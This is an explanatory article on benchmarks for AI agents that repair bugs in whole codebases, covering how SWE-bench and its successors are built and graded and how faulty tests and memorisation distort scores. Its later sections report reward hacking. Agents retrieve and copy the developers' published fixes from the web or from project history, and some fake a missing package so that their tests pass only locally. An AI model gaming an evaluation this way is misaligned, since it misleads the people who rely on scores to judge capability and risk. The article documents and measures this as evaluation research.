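# Benchmarks for AI agents that find and fix bugs in whole codebases, and how repository context affects their results

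## What does a whole-repository bug-fixing benchmark ask an agent to do?

A whole-repository bug-fixing benchmark is a collection of real software bugs, each with a written report of the problem, the program's complete source code, and tests that show whether a repair works. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well AI systems do an everyday part of a programmer's job, which is to read a bug report, find the responsible code among thousands of files, and change it without breaking anything else. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) introduced the best-known example, with 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects, and its successors borrow the format. Earlier benchmarks usually tested coding models on self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code could solve.

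Every system under test is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Its context is the text available to it when it produces its next output, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. A repository is a project's full set of files together with the record of past changes. A model on its own can only produce text, so to work on a repository it needs an agent scaffold, a program that lets it search, read, edit and run code over many steps and adds the result of each step to the context. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, and the full record of the agent's steps and their outputs on one task is called a trajectory.

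### From a merged fix to a mark

Every SWE-bench task began as ordinary work on GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A user opens an issue, which is a written bug report or change request. A developer responds with a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. The project's maintainers merge the changes if they accept them.

One such issue concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user passed the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function `kernS` and got an error because the function used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good task because the report is short and anyone can reproduce the crash.

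To turn such episodes into tasks, Jimenez and colleagues downloaded about 93,000 pull requests from the twelve projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (indicated by a phrase such as "fixes #24") and that changed at least one test file. They then split each developer's changes by file path into a test patch, containing the changes to test files, and a gold patch, containing everything else. The gold patch is the developers' own fix and serves as the reference solution.

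To bring the bug back, they next restored the repository to each pull request's base commit, the snapshot of the code to which the developer's changes apply. They also left out any issue comment posted after the developer's first commit, since later comments might give away the solution.

Half or more of the candidates then failed a trial run. Jimenez and colleagues installed each old snapshot and ran the tests twice, once with only the test patch and once with the gold patch added. They kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also threw out tasks whose tests called functions that the gold patch introduced, because nobody could guess the names from the issue. Of the 2,294 remaining tasks, 386 come from SymPy.

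The trial run also sorts the tests into two groups:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place. They check that the bug is gone.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after. They check that the patch has not broken something that used to work.

In the SymPy task, the developers had added an assertion to an existing test, checking that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. That test fails on the old code, so it belongs to FAIL_TO_PASS. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. Both groups come only from the test files that the developers changed in the pull request that fixed the bug. As Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a patch can therefore break other parts of the project and still get full marks.

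The agent receives the issue and the restored repository. It does not see the gold patch or the test patch, but it can run the project's older tests, which are still in the repository. Groups that run the benchmark add their own precautions. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it tells the model not to modify the tests, cuts off network access and deletes any project history later than the issue, so that the agent cannot look up the human fix.

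What the agent hands in is a patch, a text file that names each file to change and lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. Line numbers and a few unchanged neighbouring lines show where each edit belongs. The grader, a program that marks the patch in a clean environment, then works through a fixed sequence:

1. It restores the repository to the base commit and installs the project.
2. It applies the hidden test patch.
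3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the grader trims surplus neighbouring lines, recalculates the line numbers and tries once more.
4. It runs the tests and reads the result of each from the log. A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure.

Step 3 is difficult when a model writes the patch text itself. In the 2023 experiments, each model wrote its patch from a single prompt and could not search further or run anything. Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic, produced patches that the grader could apply on 43% of tasks, but it resolved only about 2%. The share of patches that can be applied to the real files is called patch applicability, and it is distinct from the share that fix the bug. An agent that edits files in place mostly avoids this difficulty, because its scaffold can compute the patch by comparing the edited files with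 the originals.

The mark itself is all or nothing. For task *i*, let F*ᵢ* and P*ᵢ* be its FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the patch applies and 0 if it does not, and let *xᵢₜ* be 1 if test *t* passes afterwards and 0 if it does not. With *N* tasks in the benchmark,

$$s_i = a_i \prod_{t \in F_i \cup P_i} x_{it}, \qquad \text{resolve rate} = \frac{100\%}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

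A task's score is the product of its test results (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so a single failing test makes the score 0. The resolve rate is the share of tasks with a score of 1. Claude 2's best resolve rate in 2023 was 1.96%, or 45 of 2,294 tasks.

To see how strict this is, suppose a function `first_word(text)` returns `text.split()[0]`, which splits the text at any white space and takes the first piece. An empty text has no pieces, so the program crashes, and the issue asks for an empty result instead. An agent changes the expression to `text.split(" ")[0]`, which splits at each space character.

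| Test | Group | Old code | Gold patch | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `first_word("")` gives `""` | FAIL_TO_PASS | fails | passes | passes |
| `first_word("red fox")` gives `"red"` | PASS_TO_PASS | passes | passes | passes |
| `first_word(" red fox")` gives `"red"` | PASS_TO_PASS | passes | passes | fails |

The patch fixes the reported crash, but text that starts with a space now yields an empty result, because the new expression treats the empty string before that space as the first piece. The score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, the same as for submitting no patch. Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved" and counted it separately from patches that change nothing the tests can detect. They found that most patches that applied but did not resolve the issue failed every FAIL_TO_PASS test. The resolve rate ignores these distinctions. That is defensible, since a maintainer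 would not merge the `first_word` patch either, but it also means that one badly written test can make a correct repair count as a failure.

Groups often leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their machines, so scores on the same benchmark can be based on different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI scores models on 484 of the 500 tasks in the Verified subset, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The effect is usually small. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks it skips would move GPT-5 Mini's score on the benchmark's own leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

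### Why the agent cannot simply read everything

Leaving tests aside, a SWE-bench codebase averages 3,010 files and 438,000 lines. Assume ten tokens to a line:

438,000 lines × 10 tokens per line = 4,380,000 tokens

Ten tokens a line is a rough estimate and probably low. One prompt that Jimenez and colleagues describe in detail had 1,558 lines and 20,882 tokens, or about 13 tokens a line.

Of the commercial models tested in 2023, Claude 2 had the largest context window, at 100,000 tokens. The average codebase would have filled it almost 44 times. Several leading developers have since offered models that accept about a million tokens, but that is still less than a quarter of the average codebase. Codebases vary widely in size, though. By the same arithmetic, Requests, a small library for fetching web pages, comes to about 300,000 tokens and would fit in a million-token window, while the astronomy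 library Astropy comes to about eight million. Even when a codebase fits, a model may not make good use of several hundred thousand tokens of code at once. Later benchmarks such as LongCodeBench test this directly.

The average gold patch adds or removes only 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, about one line for every 13,000 in the codebase. Someone or something has to choose which small part of the repository the model will see, and the model has little chance of fixing a faulty function it never sees. Identifying the files, functions or lines responsible for a bug is called fault localisation, and it is part of the task in a whole-repository benchmark even though the grader doesn't score it.

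### What each later design changed

The first complaint about SWE-bench was that some of its tasks were unfair. One task is based on a report that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignores a setting called `copy`. To pass the hidden test, the function must issue a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is being phased out) with the exact wording that scikit-learn's developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees. To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task on how clear the issue was and how fair the tests were. OpenAI removed any task that received a severe rating from even one of them, which eliminated 68.3% of the sample. It then assembled SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, from the rest.

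The best result for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of that rise could reflect easier tasks. OpenAI responds that scores also rose within each band of difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. Even so, selecting for clear issues and unambiguous tests favours small repairs. Brand and Denain report that the screeners judged 39% of Verified tasks to need under fifteen minutes and another 52% under an hour. They also found that nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a web framework.

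Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, built *SWE-Bench Pro* to require larger changes. They counted 161 SWE-bench Verified tasks that needed a change of only one or two lines. For their own benchmark, they discarded trivial edits, looked for changes that spanned several files, and took no more than 100 tasks from any one repository. The gold patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

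Larger changes are harder to specify, so people rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests would call. In a task from Open Library, a catalogue of books, one requirement is that a list called `STAGED_SOURCES` include the entry `"google_books"`. This spares the agent from guessing an arbitrary name. But programmers don't ordinarily get such a list of requirements, and Deng and colleagues concede that the added detail may make the problems too prescriptive.

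Pro also responds to contamination, a model's exposure during training to benchmark problems or their solutions. Its 1,865 tasks fall into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks, which anyone can download. They come from projects under copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect those terms to keep AI companies from training on the code.
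- The held-out set has 858 tasks from other copyleft projects. Scale AI keeps it private, as a later check on whether developers have tuned their models to the public set.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of start-up companies. Scale AI publishes the scores but not the code.

A licence can deter a company from training on code but does not prove that the company left it out of its training data, so the commercial set offers stronger protection. GPT-5 resolved 23.3% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) interprets the drop as a sign that unseen code better measures a model's ability to generalise. The drop may also reflect difficulty, since the paper describes the commercial codebases as more complex, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

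Two other variants test whether skill in Python carries over to other kinds of software. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-bench Multimodal*, collected 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects that draw things on a screen, such as maps, diagrams and web page components. Every task has an image or video in its issue or its tests, and human reviewers judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks whose issues included one. For 69 tasks the tests compare screenshots pixel by pixel. (The official SWE-bench site now lists 480 tasks.)

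SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 text-only tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages. Kabir, who built it with the SWE-bench team, kept it small so it would run quickly. In his test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% on SWE-bench Verified. He could not tell how much of the gap came from the languages rather than the difficulty of the particular tasks. Despite the similar name, *Multi-SWE-bench* is a separate benchmark, with 2,132 tasks in eight languages.

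All of these are fixed collections, and once a collection is public, later models may train on its tasks. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process so that they could keep adding fresh tasks. The slow step had been working out how to install each old project. They gave that job to a language model, which reads a project's documentation and set-up files, writes an installation recipe and revises it if the installation fails. The model produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The process yielded 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, and 294 of those tasks make up the benchmark. They know each issue's date, so they can flag any result where the issue is older than the model.

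They also standardised the runs, giving every model the same scaffold, the same prompts and up to 128,000 tokens of context. Each model attempts every task five times, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On tasks from March and April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick resolved an average of 12.2% per run, but 27.6% at least once in five runs. Automation makes quality harder to control. A language model also rates how clear and fair each task is, and Badertdinov and colleagues found that its verdicts on the tests matched those of human reviewers 67% of the time.

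| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Source | Typical gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | Python | Merged pull requests from 12 popular repositories | Mean 32.8 lines in 1.7 files |
| Verified | 500 | Python | Human-screened subset of SWE-bench | Mean 5 lines for fixes under 15 minutes, 14 for fixes of 15 minutes to an hour |
| Pro | 1,865 | Mainly Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript | Commits from 23 copyleft and 18 commercial repositories | Mean 107.4 lines in 4.1 files |
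| Multimodal | 619 | Mainly JavaScript and TypeScript | Pull requests with images, from 17 repositories | Median 27 lines in 2 files |
| Multilingual | 300 | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust | Pull requests from 42 repositories | Median 10 lines |
| SWE-rebench | 294, from a pool of 21,336 | Python | Regularly refreshed pull requests, 169 repositories | 1 to 15 files, by rule |

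The last column mixes means and medians, so its figures are not directly comparable. A few very large gold patches, including one of 5,888 lines, raise the SWE-bench mean. The median SWE-bench patch changes about 15 lines, usually within one function, so a typical Multimodal repair is nearly twice as long, although it looks shorter in the table.

### Fixed pipelines and agents that choose their own steps

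A benchmark sets the problem and the scoring but not the method for solving it. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed how well a fixed pipeline could do when the model never decides which step comes next. The program gives the model the issue and a tree of the repository's file names, and the model picks out files that look suspicious. A similarity search over the code adds more files. The program then provides an outline of those files, with only the header lines of classes and functions, and the model selects parts to read in full. After reading them, the model chooses where to edit and writes several candidate patches. It then writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs these along with the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the top one.

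Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, for about $0.70 each. No open-source agent did better at the time. Xia and colleagues argued that agents could not make good use of their freedom to choose their own steps, because an agent might take 30 or 40 turns on one issue and a mistake in one turn could throw off all the later ones.

The developers of SWE-bench later went to the other extreme with mini-SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines long and gives the model one tool, the bash command line, according to *Nano SWE Agent*, the developers' description of the program on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. In the SymPy task, the model might start with a command that searches every file for `kernS`. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the end of the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation and writes its next command,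 perhaps to print part of a file. This repeats until the model submits. Nothing is removed, so the context is the trajectory, and it grows with each step. The developers report a score of more than 74% on Verified.

That number isn't comparable with the 32% for Agentless, because both the models and the tasks differ. Studies that tried both approaches on new kinds of tasks give better evidence. Agentless depends on a tool that analyses Python code, and it resolved none of the Multimodal development tasks until Yang and colleagues wrote a JavaScript version of that tool. On the Multimodal test set, SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, resolved 12% of tasks, and the next best system resolved 6%. Deng and colleagues tried Agentless on Pro, found that it had trouble editing several files at once, and continued with only SWE-agent. But with GPT-4o on Verified in 2024, Agentless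 resolved 33.2% and SWE-agent 23%, according to Brand and Denain. The Agentless pipeline seems to have helped most when models were weak and the tasks resembled those it was designed for.

Pipelines and agents call for different experiments on context. In a pipeline, the experimenter controls what the model reads before it writes a patch, and can shorten or alter that text while keeping everything else fixed. An agent gathers its own context, so changing what it reads at one step may change what it looks for at the next.

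A resolve rate therefore describes a model and a scaffold together. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on Lite, depending on the scaffold. The gap is smaller for newer models, but it still exists. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command-line scaffold and 54.7% with OpenAI's own. To compare models alone, the SWE-bench team runs them all in mini-SWE-agent, but it warns that results from the scaffold's first and second major versions may not be comparable.

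### Who relies on the scores

AI companies quote these scores when they release a model, and Verified had become a standard metric in these announcements (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tracks Pro scores on a public dashboard to inform debate about AI risk.

OpenAI also uses the results in its own safety decisions. It created Verified as part of its work on the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for judging whether a model could cause severe harm. At that time, the ability to do software engineering without supervision was one component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Under a later version of the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI treats the benchmark as one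 evaluation among several, but an error in the score can still do harm. Verified was created out of concern that scores were too low, which would make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Scores that are too high are also a problem, because they can hide how little a model manages on code it has never seen.

The best public scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In the same article, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

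## How much of a score comes from faulty tests, memorised fixes or looking up the answer?

A resolve rate doesn't accurately measure an agent's skill if the tests wrongly accept or reject patches, if the model saw the fix during training, or if the agent found the fix on the internet during the run. Over-strict tests lower scores, while lenient tests, memorisation and look-up raise them, so an ordinary-looking score can contain large errors that partly cancel out. Auditors have measured the test errors and look-up. Memorisation is harder to measure, and it causes the most trouble for experiments on repository context.

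### Tests that reject correct repairs

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 Verified tasks, just over a quarter of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix need not share, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description never requested.

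In the task pylint-4551, a correct patch can fail because of a function's name. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, so that an argument declared as a string would appear as `a : String`. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports but the issue never mentions. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with any other name, the import fails before any test in the file runs, and the agent scores zero even if its diagrams are correct.

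The task description for sympy-18199 mentions only one of the three bugs that the developers' pull request fixed in a single function. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks for being hard to pass. The audit found faults in 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and gives no count for the other 362. Even so, 16.4% is well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate on Epoch AI's page about SWE-bench Verified.

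*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to check all 500 tasks. Each model judged from the issue and the tests whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. One task that failed this check, django-16667, involves a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return the exact text `"0-0-0"`, which the issue never mentions. A repair that returned the submitted date unchanged, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

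Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as over-strict only if both judges agreed. Among tasks already labelled from earlier evidence, both judges flagged 89% of the over-strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. They then flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. On average, the 30 best submissions to Verified resolved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

That gap alone doesn't show that the tests are at fault, since the flagged tasks might be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen only the requirements that the issue left open. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the flagged tasks' FAIL_TO_PASS tests but broken nothing else, 61% passed the looser tests. Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Many of these were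 incomplete repairs. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of those patches are surely wrong, so the faulty tests lower scores by less than this.

Pro's designers had tried to prevent this problem by adding lists of requirements and function names to each task. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter first compared the instructions, the tests and past attempts, and picked out 286 suspect tasks. Two reviews of those tasks followed:

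- Agents with access to each repository ran tests and read the surrounding code, to see whether an apparently missing detail could be worked out from the project's conventions. A researcher then made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

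The two reviews differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent review in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so both totals leave out any faults in those tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro five months after making it.

Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, measured how often Pro's and DeepSWE's tests misjudged individual patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. The sample is small, the judge can err, and Datacurve has an interest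 in the result. If the 24% figure is right, though, an agent that wrote only correct patches would score just 76% on Pro.

### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Lenient tests have the opposite effect. The task in django-14122 is to stop Django from adding a table's default sort fields to the clause that groups rows in a database query. The tests cover only the default sort order. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a regression they miss in queries where the programmer specifies an order.

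In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues estimated how often such gaps matter. They wrote tests for code that the original tests never reached, then produced plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch those too. When they regraded 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 best submissions to Verified, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

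Some of those rejections may themselves be unfair. *TestJack* (2026) points out that the developers' fix often includes behaviour that neither the issue nor the official tests require. An agent may have no way of knowing it should copy that behaviour, so an extra test for it can have the same fault as pylint-4551. Taken at face value, the two regrading studies put the errors on Verified at up to 12 points in one direction and nearly 17 in the other. One figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the errors fall on different tasks and affect each agent differently.

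### Repairing the tests, or writing new ones

Scale AI and Reflection AI, another AI company, released a repaired version of Pro's public set in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. That is more than OpenAI judged broken, largely because it counts 223 tasks in which only the grading files changed. Some of the old grading scripts ran a repository's entire test suite and ran out of memory or time. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement missing from the instructions.

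One of these comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for known security flaws. The instructions told the agent to list installed Mac applications and, if it could not read an application's name, to use its folder's name. Agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample` because the gold patch removes `.app`. Dan and colleagues added a phrase to the instructions saying to remove `.app`, and all five systems they tried then solved the task, which none had solved before.

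They never changed a test to fit the instructions, since that would change what the task measures. If the test was wrong, they discarded the task. To check each repair suggested by an audit, they gave the new instructions to a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the gold patch. They kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests.

A detailed enough description, though, gives away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) illustrates this with a Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The tests import a new function called `get_best_parsable_locale`. A short hint gives its name, file and arguments. A hint thirteen times as long, modelled on Pro's own descriptions, also gives the command to run, the language settings to prefer and the error to raise, which the agent would otherwise have to work out itself.

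The same study tested how many names a task needs to reveal, using 131 Pro tasks that introduce new ones. A strict rule revealed only the names that the gold patch and its tests share, an average of 1.2 per task. A broad rule modelled on Pro revealed an average of 17.2. GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 69.5% of the tasks under the strict rule and between 70.2% and 72.5% under three broader rules. That is a gap of one to four tasks, which could easily be chance with one run per task. For this model, revealing one or two names helped nearly as much as revealing many more.

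Other groups have stopped relying on old pull requests. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, and Epoch AI describes its tests as hand-written checks of what the program does, however it is implemented. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each of the benchmark's 150 tasks. Each task's writer tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a correct but unusual one to see whether the grader rejects it. For complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which would directly address the `get_annotation` problem. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, but FrontierCode also grades style and restraint, so this score is not a resolve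 rate and is weak evidence of whether the patches worked.

### What models remember

A model can pass over-strict tests by using details it memorised in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had this information from training, so it could pass a test that would have been unfair to a newcomer.

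To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much specific information the three models gave that GPT-5 had not supplied. Each of the three could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task number, Gemini 3 Flash returned the change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in Astropy word for word.

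The username rule is part of the fix, but the Astropy comment was in the original code and the fix deleted it, so quoting it shows only that the model had memorised Astropy's source. OpenAI published selected examples but no count of affected tasks, so the probe establishes contamination without measuring its effect on scores. The same probe of Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

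Counting contaminated tasks directly requires a model's training data, which companies rarely release. The training data for StarCoder, an open model for code, has been released. Zhou and colleagues searched it and found that 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of the full SWE-bench overlapped with it (cited in Prathifkumar et al., 2025).

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of memorisation in models' answers. They gave ten models an issue and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of Verified tasks. On 245 similar tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and PyTorch, no model scored above 53%.

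Some issues contain a file path or an import statement, which makes the question easy. Liang and colleagues removed those and still found the same pattern. For o3, accuracy on the remaining issues was:

| Source of the issues | Correct file named |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% |
| Newer issues from the SWE-bench projects | 50% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 47% |

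Memorisation would produce a decline from the best-known tasks to the least-known ones, but part of the decline has explanations that don't involve memorised fixes. OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks for their clear issues, which should make the faulty file easier to guess. Projects also differ in how predictably they name their files, and a programmer who had worked on Django for years could often identify the right one without looking. That familiarity is useful, though it won't help with a company's private code.

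Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each faulty passage and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one edited passage of the gold patch exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and the other models did so in 11.7% to 21.4%. The prompt did not include the issue, so it gave the models no reason to produce a fix. But many edits in Verified are only a line or two long, and a model can sometimes match a short line by chance.

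### Why memory makes context look unnecessary

Experiments on context compare the resolve rate when a model sees the right code with the rate when it sees less or worse code. Memory shrinks the difference. Suppose that a model can solve a share *m* of the tasks from memory, whatever it sees, and that faulty tests make it fail a share *f* whatever it sees. On the remaining tasks it resolves a share *a* with good context and *b* with poor context. Then

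$$R_{\text{good}} - R_{\text{poor}} = \big[m + (1-m-f)a\big] - \big[m + (1-m-f)b\big] = (1-m-f)(a-b)$$

If *a* is 50% and *b* is 10%, the true difference is 40 points. If the model remembers 40% of the tasks (*m*) and no tests are faulty, its scores are 70% and 46%, and the measured difference falls to 24 points. If faulty tests also block 15% of the tasks (*f*), the difference falls to 18 points, and a researcher who trusted the measured scores would underestimate the effect of good context by more than half. These numbers are invented, but any *m* or *f* above zero makes the measured difference smaller than the true one.

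The same thing can happen when the model remembers only where the faulty code is. If the model already knows the path, a search tool that returns the wrong files does little harm, and a compression method that deletes the file list appears to save tokens without lowering the score.

The usual remedy for memorised fixes is to use new tasks. SWE-rebench keeps collecting them, but any public task becomes old within a model generation or two. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, and their solutions were not submitted to the projects, so there was no published fix to learn. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private. Both benchmarks still use open-source repositories whose layout a model may know, and o3's 50% on newer issues suggests how much that knowledge can help. Private code, such as Pro's commercial set, is safer for experiments on context, although outsiders cannot inspect its tests.

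### Finding the fix during the run

An agent can look up a fix it hasn't memorised. A short web search will usually find the merged repair, which may also be in the repository's history if whoever built the test environment left later changes in it. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports how often this happens. Jain works at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer.

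Cursor had a language model read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 running at maximum effort on Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of them, the agent had found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web and copied it almost exactly. In another 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The test machine had a newer version of jq installed, and the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and looked for the fix.

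Jain then reran the benchmarks in a sealed environment, with no project history and no internet access except to approved sources of software packages.

| Model | Benchmark | Open | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
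| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

A model that looks up a fix may not have needed it. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on Pro involved a retrieved fix, those successes account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model apparently solved about three-quarters of those tasks anyway, by reasoning or from memory. Similarly, while preparing Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the published solution on 351 tasks that it solved. It still solved 237 of them when they blocked GitHub.

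Copying the developers' fix also lets an agent pass over-strict tests, because that fix has the exact names and wording the tests require. This may partly explain how Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on a benchmark whose tests, by Datacurve's estimate, reject about a quarter of correct patches.

Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Jain uses the results to argue for private benchmarks like Cursor's own. But Cursor's model had the largest drop on Pro. Cursor also used old copies of SWE-bench's images (the packaged environments in which agents run), made before SWE-bench removed later project history from them. The newer images stop agents from finding answers in that history, but not from finding them on the web, which was much more common.

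How often models copy fixes depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Jain saw more attempts to copy when the prompt told the model not to stop working. When Dan and colleagues ran the newer Claude Opus 5 on Pro V2 with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. Older models seem to have gained little from open access. When CAIS blocked GitHub and hid the project history, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on Pro, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different scaffolds, but it gives no sign that Anthropic's score was inflated.

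Agents can still pass tests misleadingly after their network access is blocked. In Dan and colleagues' tests, some agents could not download a software package they needed, so they made a fake one outside the files included in the patch. Their code passed in the agents' own environments but failed when the grader applied the patch to a clean copy. Pro V2 now requires grading on a clean copy. Agents without network access also lose documentation that a programmer would normally consult, so their scores reflect work under unusual restrictions.

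### Current scores and what the laboratories report

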